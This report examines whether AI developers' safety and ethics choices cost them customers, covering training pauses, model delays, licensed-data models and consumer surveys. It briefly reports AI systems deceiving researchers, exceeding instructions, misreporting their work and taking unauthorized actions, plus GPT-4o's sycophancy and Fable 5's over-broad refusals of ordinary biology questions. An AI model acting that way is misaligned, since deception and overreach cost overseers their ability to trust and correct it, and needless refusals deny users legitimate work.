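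Customers may have noticed the slowdown in new features more than any loss of capability. In the spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

Both companies slowed parts of their training in August, so neither gave the other much chance to get ahead. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither was stopping training altogether.

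### GPT-6 Astra and the model that never came out

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It confirmed the finding on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that parts of Astra's development and release were delayed by "several weeks", but doesn't give the original launch date.

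At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI also warned other customers that its monitoring might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement mostly benefits people who might otherwise be attacked, rather than the customers whose work is interrupted.

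GPT-6.2 Astra came with stricter cyber safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A firm that tests its clients' systems for weaknesses may therefore get less from the model than it would expect from the benchmark scores.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped it in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was unhappy with how well the model stayed within its instructions and how it described its work to users. The model had also tried to deceive researchers during testing, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

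OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of GPT-6.1 on 17 November. If it had planned to launch GPT-6.1 on 31 October, customers waited 17 days for the replacement, which is 0.7 points at a rate of 14 points a year (17 ÷ 365 × 14). If it had planned to launch on 1 October, they waited 47 days, which is 1.9 points at 15 points a year (47 ÷ 365 × 15).

OpenAI slipped to third on the Intelligence Index during the wait, and the new model moved it back to second. Customers who waited did get lower token prices than GPT-6 Astra's.

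### Revenue during the delays

OpenAI had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, even though the quarter included the July pause, Astra's delay and most of the September pause. Revenue might have grown faster without the delays, and a training pause would mostly affect sales of later models, so the fourth quarter will be a better test.

Investors don't seem to have been put off either. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had also postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, though Bloomberg does not link that decision to the pauses.

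The Fable 5 suspension probably cost Anthropic little subscription revenue. The company had included the model in its paid plans at no extra charge until 22 June, and it offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded after the launch and cancelled by 20 June. Firms that paid by the token could no longer buy Fable 5 but could still buy Opus 4.8. Quarterly revenue totals are too coarse to show whether some customers left during the suspension and others replaced them.

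### Were the motives ethical?

Self-interest explains OpenAI's delays about as well as ethics does. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so the company had reason to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about customers. The summer pause followed an incident that harmed other companies, and a second incident could have brought lawsuits or stricter laws. OpenAI also had to keep its employees, and several senior safety staff had already left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

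Mythos Preview is harder to explain this way. Anthropic kept its best model off the general market for nine weeks, although its safety framework didn't require it to, and promised the organisations it gave access to up to $100 million of free use.

A sceptic could reply that calling a model too dangerous to sell is very effective advertising. The chosen organisations were also valuable potential customers. Once their free use ran out, Anthropic would charge them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the contracts job that costs $64 with Fable 5.2 would have cost $200. A model priced this high may have been too expensive to run for everyone anyway. When Anthropic did release Fable 5, its filters also restricted distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. That restriction protects Anthropic's business as well as the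 public.

Still, some outsiders were convinced that the danger was real. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the chosen testers, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019, which was based on a general worry about a model that turned out to be harmless. Mythos Preview had already found specific flaws, and the maintainers of the affected software had patched the ones Anthropic described.

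In August, a buyer who wanted to reward willingness to delay would have had trouble choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, and on August 31 Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some of its training.

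## Do models trained only on licensed or open data lag?

Models trained only on licensed or open data lag well behind the frontier, but their data restrictions explain only part of the gap. In the closest comparison, a small model trained on openly licensed text scored about 3 points lower than one trained the same way on ordinary web text. Excluding only websites that object to AI training made almost no difference to general knowledge. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from smaller budgets and less training after pretraining.

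### What the objection requires

Language models learn mostly from web pages, which developers copy with programs called crawlers. Much of this text is copyrighted, and developers rarely ask or pay the people who wrote it. Critics object that companies take writers' work without consent and then sell products that compete with them. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of the public and of people who work on language technology, suggests why the two groups might disagree. Practitioners may find it too slow and expensive to trace rights-holders, while the public may not think that better AI products justify profiting from unpaid work.

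A developer that fully accepts the objection can use only the first three kinds of text in this table.

| Kind of text | Why the developer may use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | The rights-holder agreed by contract | A publisher's archive |
| Public domain | No copyright applies | Very old novels |
| Openly licensed | The author lets anyone reuse it, often on conditions | Wikipedia |
| Published for inspection | Anyone can see what the developer used, but the authors gave no permission | Dolma |

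Dolma is a collection of mostly web text that AI2, an American non-profit research institute, compiled and used to train its OLMo models. Its open licence covers only the collection, not the documents in it, as Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1*. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* gives OLMo as an example of ethically collected data. That description is fair if the concern is secrecy, because writers can search Dolma for their own work, but they never agreed to its use.

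Even open licences need checking, because some forbid commercial use or adaptations. Kandpal and colleagues exclude both kinds. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch-first collection, also excludes licences that require adaptations to carry the same terms, in case a model counts as an adaptation, and this excludes Wikipedia. Some people also upload another person's work under a false licence, a practice called licence laundering, and Kandpal and colleagues dropped several large sources because of it. They also avoided text generated by models trained on unlicensed work. They acknowledge that an author who chose an open licence may never have considered AI training.

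### The Common Pile and its Comma models

The Common Pile contains about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, computer code and parliamentary debates. Kandpal and colleagues used a filtered version to train two Comma models with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The table compares them with ordinary models of about the same size. The average covers 11 tests, including the three shown.

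| Model | Training tokens | Average | General knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
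| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma matches the models trained on the same number of tokens, but those date from 2023 and early 2024, and training methods had improved by the time Comma came out in June 2025. Qwen3, which Alibaba released around the same time as Comma, scores 14 points higher than Comma 2T on average and solves more than twice as many programming problems.

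*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a smaller successor to Comma with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on about 170 billion tokens of the Common Pile. It did better than other models of its size that avoid risky data, but worse than Comma and models trained on copyrighted text.

### Apertus and OLMo

The Swiss Apertus models are larger and have looser data rules. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Most of the text came from web pages. The team removed sites whose owners disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may copy a site. It applied the January 2025 versions of these files even to pages copied years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

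The lack of an opt-out therefore counted as permission, which greatly increases how much data is left. For the next version, Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) considered keeping material from one large image collection only if the site it came from appeared in their robots.txt database. That would have removed 96% of the collection, compared with 2% under their opt-out rule. Apertus's developers respect authors' objections better than most developers do, but they don't have authors' consent, so in that respect Apertus is closer to OLMo than to Comma.

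The next table gives Hernández-Cano and colleagues' average scores for the first Apertus models after they were trained to follow instructions. OLMo 2 is fully open. Meta and Alibaba published the weights of the Llama and Qwen models but not their training data.

| Model | Knowledge and common sense | Coding and mathematics | Reasoning and instructions | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
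| Apertus 70B | 63.4 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 68.0 | 56.7 | 75.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 74.3 | 83.8 | 69.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 58.8 | 44.2 | 56.0 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.8 | 68.8 | 73.3 | 60.4 |

OLMo 2 is less than half the size of the larger Apertus model but beats it on everything except cultural knowledge. OLMo 2 also almost matches Llama on knowledge and common sense. So a developer can publish all its training data and still come close to an ordinary model in some areas, at least if it doesn't have to get every author's permission.

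Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, added images, audio and an optional reasoning mode. Xu and colleagues report that it improved on nearly every benchmark and that the 8-billion-weight version followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including those with secret training data. They acknowledge that fully open models still trail models whose developers publish only the weights. The weights-only models are also far from the frontier, scoring at best about half as high as the leader on the Intelligence Index.

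### How much does the data matter?

To isolate the effect of the data, Kandpal and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their training text. Each had 1.7 billion weights and processed 28 billion tokens. The model trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8 across seven tests, while one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7. A model trained on an older, less filtered web collection averaged 40.9, so filtering mattered about as much as licensing.

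The whole 3-point loss came from less suitable text. The Common Pile model was level with the FineWeb model or slightly ahead on school science and general knowledge, but 8 points behind on everyday situations and physical common sense. Openly licensed text includes plenty of research papers and patents but few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. Both models scored below 30% on the general knowledge test, though, where guessing gets 25%, so that result is weak evidence about larger models.

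*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested the looser Apertus rule by training one model with 1.5 billion weights on a web collection and another on the same collection without the sites that had opted out. The first model averaged 42.5 on ten general tests and the second 42.8. Without one erratic test, the second model would be 0.3 points behind, still a negligible difference. Removing another 1,158 news publishers hardly changed the average either.

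Excluding sites that had opted out did leave the model with somewhat less knowledge from tables and lists, and somewhat less resistance to deliberately misleading claims. In a separate test, adding medical sites that had opted out noticeably improved performance on medical questions, so a hospital might lose more than an ordinary user by choosing a model trained without such sites. Several of the researchers lead the Apertus project and so had an interest in finding a small loss, but they published these exceptions.

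The loss is small partly because other sites republish articles from publishers that opt out. After the filtering, 0.27% of documents still shared a passage of about 50 tokens with the New York Times, compared with 0.35% before. The model could still learn from the newspaper's work even though the newspaper had opted out, which is a problem for anyone who hopes opt-outs will protect authors.

### Less text and less computing power

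The amount of text matters more for large models than for these small ones. After filtering, the Common Pile contains about 1.8 terabytes of text, or roughly 460 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train Comma on 2 trillion tokens, and a model learns less from each repetition. Matching Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take about 78 passes through the whole collection. The supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but a developer with a frontier budget could still afford to train on far more text than is openly licensed.

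Comma's developers were also short of computing power. A common estimate of the number of calculations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For Comma 2T this gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²². For Qwen3 8B it gives 1.7 × 10²⁴, about 20 times as much. The 14-point gap between them therefore reflects a far larger budget as well as different data, and nobody has trained a Comma model on Qwen3's budget to separate the two.

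Apertus 70B used more training compute, 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula, but still scores 14 points below Qwen3 8B at coding and mathematics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of extra reinforcement learning, which most rival models had received. Apertus 1.5 did get this training, and its results support their explanation. Its reasoning mode raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points, so consent restrictions on training data had little to do with that part of the gap.

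Money still limits the Apertus project. Xu and colleagues gave the larger Apertus 1.5 model only half the additional training they had planned because they needed the computers for its successor.

### What Fairly Trained certifies

A buyer who cares about consent can look for a certificate from Fairly Trained, a non-profit that checks how developers get their data. Its Licensed Model Certification requires all of a model's training data to be licensed by contract, openly licensed on suitable terms, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The same rule applies to any other model the developer builds on or uses to write training text. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights to the data and keep records of the data it used.

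Apertus and OLMo would not meet a requirement to use only licensed or open data, because they were trained on ordinary web pages. Even Comma, which was trained on the Common Pile, might have to drop some books. The Common Pile includes books published before 1929, which are in the public domain in the United States, but a book from that period by a European author who died in 1960 is still under copyright in the author's home country.

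Fairly Trained reviews a written submission from the developer every year, which is a weaker check than inspecting the data itself. It also accepts a licence from a record label or picture library as consent, even if the musician or photographer would have refused. Its certificate does not cover safety or military use.

No leading chatbot is known to have the certificate. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would have to train new models to qualify, because they trained the existing ones on large amounts of web text without asking each author. The fees can't be the obstacle, since the largest companies would pay only $6,000 a year plus $500 to apply. KL3M, a language model made for legal work, has had the certificate since 2024. Its training data, almost entirely government documents, came last in Kandpal and colleagues' comparison of training collections, scoring 36.2.

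### What people already use these models for

Apertus is good enough for some jobs that don't need a frontier model. According to CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre where the team trained it, the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a Basel news site, runs it in its newsroom to prepare local political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. Researchers have also built medical models on it. Imanol Schlag, a project leader, says Apertus is not meant to compete with frontier models.

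Individuals can use the smaller version of Apertus for free and without a login through Public AI's chatbot (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). But someone who wants a model trained only with every author's permission would have to reject Apertus too.

### Is training on public text fair?

Many people think that developers need no permission to train on copyrighted work. Human writers learn by reading other people's books, and copyright protects a work's words but not the facts or style a reader picks up from it. The Library Copyright Alliance, an American library group cited by Fan and colleagues, holds that training is generally fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. It accepts that output too similar to a protected work infringes copyright. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* explains that a copyright exception in the European Union lets developers mine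 public text unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form.

By the end of 2025, courts had given mixed answers:

- **Thomson Reuters v. Ross (February 2025).** A US judge rejected fair use for a company that had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool. The tool was not a chatbot.
- **Bartz v. Anthropic (June 2025).** A US judge held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims.
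- **Kadrey v. Meta (June 2025).** Another US judge ruled for Meta because the authors had shown too little harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.
- **GEMA v. OpenAI (November 2025).** A court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

All four rulings came from lower courts, and higher courts can overturn them. They suggest that a developer is safest when it buys its copies, prevents its model from reproducing them word for word and doesn't replace the originals in the market. Preventing word-for-word reproduction is technically feasible. The Apertus team excluded a random share of tokens from the prediction task, so the model was never trained to reproduce a whole passage exactly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the model could not recite test passages even after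 training on them 128 times.

An author may still object to training that a court allows. A model can produce thousands of competing books a day, which a person who reads a novel usually doesn't, and a law written before chatbots may not have settled what a company owes the people whose work it trained on. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying everyone would cost billions of dollars even at low wages. Finding millions of authors would add to that cost. Respecting a refusal is much cheaper. If a general-purpose model performs almost as well when its developer leaves out the sites that object, the developer can hardly argue that it needs their work.

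## Do customers pay for safety and ethics?

Customers pay for some kinds of safety that protect them, especially privacy, though probably less than they tell researchers they would. There is little evidence that many of them pay a developer extra to protect other people, and some measures that reduce risks to others put customers off. Businesses, which provide most of the revenue, seem to choose mainly on performance, price and confidentiality.

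### What American users trust and pay for

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works for Profound, a marketing-analytics firm, and recruited the respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The results are weighted to match the ages and education of American AI users. The table shows some of the results beside the developers' grades in the AI Safety Index.

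| Assistant | Developer's safety grade | Used it in the past month | Main assistant | Users who pay for it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | C | 85.7% | 58.2% | 25% |
| Gemini | C | 77.4% | 25.4% | 12% |
| Claude | C+ | 34.1% | 7.0% | 23% |
| Grok | F | 19.9% | 1.8% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | F | 9.7% | 0.6% | 15% |

Claude's developer, Anthropic, has the best grade in the safety assessment, but Claude's users are no more likely than ChatGPT's to pay with their own money. Grok's users are more likely to pay than Gemini's, although xAI failed the assessment and Google didn't.

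Trust doesn't explain the market shares either. Of the respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Only 41% of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, but people who already trust Anthropic may be more likely to try Claude, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Trust may also have little to do with ethics, since someone may trust Claude because its answers are accurate and know nothing about Anthropic's safety policies.

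### Concern without action

More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trains on what they type.

Zou counted how many of five protective tools each person had used, such as temporary chats or deleting their history. People who knew the training policy had used an average of 0.34 more tools than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Zou therefore attributes the gap between concern and action mainly to a lack of information. That may be partly right, but people could also learn the policy by using the tools, since anyone who looks for the setting that stops training on their conversations will come across it.

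A training policy is fairly easy to look up. If most users don't know it, even fewer probably know whether the developer tests if its models can help with biological weapons. Ignorance may therefore partly explain low spending on that kind of safety, though the survey doesn't show how much people would spend if they knew more.

### Turning choices into dollars

Each respondent also made six choices between two hypothetical subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because Zou varied these features at random, the choices show how much each one mattered on its own.

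Zou fitted a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives each plan a score based on its price and features:

score = −(a × human review) − (b × training) − (c × sponsored answers) − (d × price).

Each of the three features counts as 1 if the plan has it and 0 if it doesn't. The model predicts that the share of people who prefer plan A to plan B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

The coefficients a, b, c and d are the values that best fit the choices people made. To use invented numbers, suppose human review lowers a plan's score by 0.56 and each dollar of price lowers it by 0.05. Then review lowers the score as much as a price rise of 0.56 ÷ 0.05 = $11.20. People would split evenly between a plan without review at $20 and one with review at $8.80. If the plan with review cost $15 instead, about 58% would choose the one without review.

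Zou estimated that people would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to avoid training on their data. For highly sensitive tasks, the estimates rose to $15.24 for avoiding human review and $4.35 for avoiding training. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

These amounts are probably too high, because nobody had to pay them. The model adds up the values of the three protections, so a plan with all three would be worth $20.63 a month more than a plan with none. That is more than the price of a standard $20 subscription, which most users don't buy. The calculation also leaves out the choices in which people took neither plan. The ranking of the three protections is more believable than the dollar amounts.

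All three features mostly protect the customer, so what people would pay for them doesn't show what they would pay for tests that make a catastrophe less likely. The most valuable feature, a ban on human review, could make it harder to catch people planning an attack.

### Bidding real money for a privacy label

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of the problems of hypothetical choices by using small amounts of real money. Its 610 participants shopped on a simulated website and earned coins worth two cents each. An ordinary basket of products earned them 20 coins and one personalised by AI earned 35, but the personalised basket required sharing personal data, which might leak to a seller that would then charge them 30 coins more.

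Participants then bid for a label that would identify safe AI systems and so remove the risk in a second round. Each named a price between 0 and 30 coins, and a computer drew another price at random from the same range. If the bid was at least as high as the computer's price, the participant got the label and paid the computer's price. Participants therefore did best by bidding what the label was worth to them, because a lower bid couldn't make it cheaper and could only make them miss it at a price they would have been happy to pay.

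The label was worth at most 15 coins, which was the difference between the two baskets. People who had chosen the AI basket bid 17.7 coins on average, or about 35 cents, and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues had expected the AI users to bid less, since they had already accepted the risk. With a known 30% chance of a leak, their expected loss was only 9 coins (0.3 × 30).

Participants were mostly buying protection from losing money rather than verified privacy. Some faced no leak, only a random lottery that could trigger the same 30-coin charge, and they bid about as much to avoid it as those who faced a leak. The range on offer may also have influenced the bids, because 15 was its midpoint.

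Privacy mattered more to people once they learned that their data had leaked. They raised their bids by about three or four coins, while people who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half chose the AI basket, whether or not privacy was at stake. But when they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 34% of those sharing their age, gender and income chose it, compared with 56% of those who faced the lottery. A provider that can state a privacy risk precisely might therefore win more customers than one that offers vague reassurance. However, no developer can state the risk of a catastrophe that precisely, and no real certificate is as reliable as the label in the experiment.

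### Trust may win customers without raising the price

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults what they would pay for an AI agent to do jobs such as booking travel or managing money. The median answer was $5 a month for each job, and 30.5% of the answers were zero.

A one-point increase in trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds that someone would pay anything by 1.52. For example, if half of one group would pay, about 60% of a group whose trust was one point higher would pay. Among people willing to pay something, trust had no clear relationship with the amount, but they offered more when they expected the agent to save them money.

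If the same were true of developers, a good reputation would bring in more customers but wouldn't let a company charge each of them much more. The extra customers could still be worth a lot. But Wheeler and colleagues asked about trust in an agent to do a particular job, and people may trust an agent that books flights well without thinking about who made it.

None of these three studies measures how much customers would pay for a developer's better safety record. Zou's method could measure this by adding one more feature, such as whether outside experts test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. Researchers would need to compare the answers with real purchases, because people may claim to care more about strangers than their spending suggests.

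### Customers who prefer the less careful product

Some customers want behaviour that a careful developer would avoid. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that people in its trials had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had released the update even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off.

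The trials did not detect the problem because flattery is pleasant at the time and any harm comes later, if somebody acts on bad advice. Making a chatbot nicer can have a similar effect. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable and more sycophantic, particularly towards vulnerable people.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. So many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. Some objected because they preferred the way GPT-4o wrote or had become attached to it, not because they wanted flattery. Many users had also complained about the April update, so OpenAI was under pressure from both sides.

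### Did Claude Fable 5's refusals drive customers away?

Refusals are a better test of whether customers will put up with a worse product for other people's sake. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters so broadly that almost every biology question went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. A day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

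Fable 5's refusals gave biologists good reason to use another model, but most programmers would hardly have noticed them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on one set of graduate science questions from 93% to 56%, but its overall score on the testing company Vals AI's benchmarks by only 0.2 points.

A different restriction drew the angriest reaction. Anthropic had planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival AI models. Critics said they could no longer trust what Claude told them, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy a day after the launch. It now openly sends these requests to a weaker model. Many of these customers were asking Anthropic to be more honest, so their complaints don't show that people dislike paying for ethics.

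Many users complain about refusals, but there is much less evidence that people left because of them. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, describes Claude refusing to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history, then writing it without objection when he tried again. He was thinking of moving to Gemini, but he already considered it better value. In a poll attached to the article, 36% of 168 votes said that Claude had become too preachy and 39% reported no problems. Readers chose whether to vote, and the article was about Claude's refusals, so the poll can't be used to estimate how common the problem was. Most of Grush's trouble was with models other than Fable 5.

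Usage data would be better evidence, but the figures from OpenRouter, which sells programmers access to many companies' models, can't isolate the effect of refusals. Anthropic's share of the text that OpenRouter's customers sent was 19.1% in the week before the launch, 20.7% in launch week and 17.7% in the week after. Total traffic was growing, so Anthropic's volume in that third week was still about a quarter higher than before the launch. Its share could also have changed because Fable 5 was unavailable throughout that week under the US government's order, or because Z.ai had just released a cheap new model.

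Anthropic had restored Fable 5 by 11 July, but more than two months after its release, the model accounted for only about 11% of American firms' spending on Anthropic's products, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. The figure comes from 70,000 companies that use the payments firm Ramp. Analysts and investors mainly blamed the model's high price and said that older models could do most of the work. Willison notes that Opus 4.8 took 28% of the spending in July. Firms that chose Opus 4.8 over Fable 5, Anthropic's most restricted model, were still paying Anthropic.

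Limits on access may also have put subscribers off. Willison (2026) reports that in July Anthropic extended Fable 5 on its paid plans only until the 19th, and that subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it. He notes that Anthropic had originally attributed the limits to uncertainty about demand and computing power, whereas OpenAI seemed confident that it wouldn't have to restrict GPT-5.6 in the same way. A subscriber who moved to ChatGPT that month may have wanted a more predictable allowance rather than fewer refusals.

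Anthropic responded to the complaints in August by retraining the biology filter, and it reported 85% fewer switches to the weaker model. It says the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests and still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change made the product better for people with questions about their blood tests, but it narrowed the safety margin. If the company's tests are right, it gave up little protection to keep those customers.

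### What businesses ask for

Businesses provide most of OpenAI's revenue and an even larger share of the demand for Claude, so individuals' preferences have limited influence. Anthropic reported more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, even though only 7% of the people in Zou's survey used Claude as their main assistant.

A business can object to a safety measure, as Microsoft did with Fable 5. Anthropic's safety filters for the model require the company to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and it can keep some flagged material for up to two years. Microsoft sold Fable 5 to its customers but withheld it from its own employees because of these rules, according to Awesome Capital's *MSFT curbs internal Claude Fable use* (2026). Employees could still use other Claude models, for which Anthropic kept no data.

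A firm has sensible reasons to insist on this. Its prompts may contain clients' secrets or details of unreleased products, and it would be harmed if they leaked, whereas Anthropic's record-keeping mostly protects other people. Microsoft's decision shows only that its managers thought the filters weren't worth the risk to Microsoft's own information. They may still have thought the filters were useful.

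Cost is the other common concern. For *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke to more than 50 corporate customers and found that most firms now set budgets for AI use. A manager with a fixed budget who pays more for an ethical provider has to buy less AI, which may be hard to justify to colleagues judged on output.

Programmers who use OpenRouter have gone much further in search of low prices. Chinese developers of open models had over half of the service's usage by June 2026, up from about 2% in mid-2025, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). DeepSeek, which got an F for safety, had the most usage among them. These figures count tokens, and DeepSeek's share of spending is far smaller because its prices are so low. At the November prices for the contracts job, a customer who split the tokens equally between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.2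 Astra would spend less than 2% of the bill on DeepSeek's model. Other companies can also host open models, in which case the developer may get nothing. OpenRouter users are likely to be unusually sensitive to price, so large firms probably haven't moved as far.

### Why Anthropic's sales grew

The timing of Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that performance mattered more to businesses than safety. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* estimates that the company's annualised revenue (recent sales multiplied up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to about $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic had advertised itself as the careful developer since 2021, but its coding agent, Claude Code, had only recently become good enough for firms to hand it long jobs, which use many tokens.

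*Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) reports that by February, Claude Code was writing 4% of the public changes to software on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The three work for SemiAnalysis, an AI research firm that is a large customer of Anthropic. In an interview in Versolexis' *The supply and demand of AI tokens*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put the firm's spending on AI at a rate of $7 million. He said the spending had increased because staff, including non-programmers, had started using AI to write software, so his explanation was about what the product let them do.

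Zou's survey supports the same explanation. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, against 7% overall. Anthropic's ethics are the same whatever the task, so they can't easily explain why people prefer Claude so much more for coding.

Coding customers have also been willing to try other providers. By Sacra's count, the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew from 5% of Claude Code's total in September 2025 to 40% in January 2026. In August, Willison quoted a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% so far that quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that same month. OpenAI's revenue might have grown faster without the attack, but if many customers left in protest, new ones more than made up for the loss.

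Safety may still have contributed to Anthropic's growth, but these figures don't distinguish its effect from that of performance. A firm will give an agent longer jobs if it trusts the agent not to delete its files, and would probably call this reliability rather than safety. Some individuals switched to Claude for openly ethical reasons during the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, but a few large coding contracts can be worth more to Anthropic than many thousands of new $20 subscriptions.

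## What did the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT achieve?

The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT had no visible lasting effect on OpenAI's growth. It became part of a wider backlash that probably made OpenAI tighten the surveillance terms of a military contract, although the organisers had originally asked for something else. It also helped introduce Claude to people who had never tried it.

### From political donations to a military contract

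The campaign, called QuitGPT, began in January 2026, a month before the contract. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. The organisers also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that deports migrants, screened job applicants with a tool built on GPT-4. According to Financial News' *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026), they asked people to cancel their subscriptions and use Gemini, Claude or an open-source model until OpenAI's leaders pledged to stop funding Trump, the Republican Party and the technology industry's political funds.

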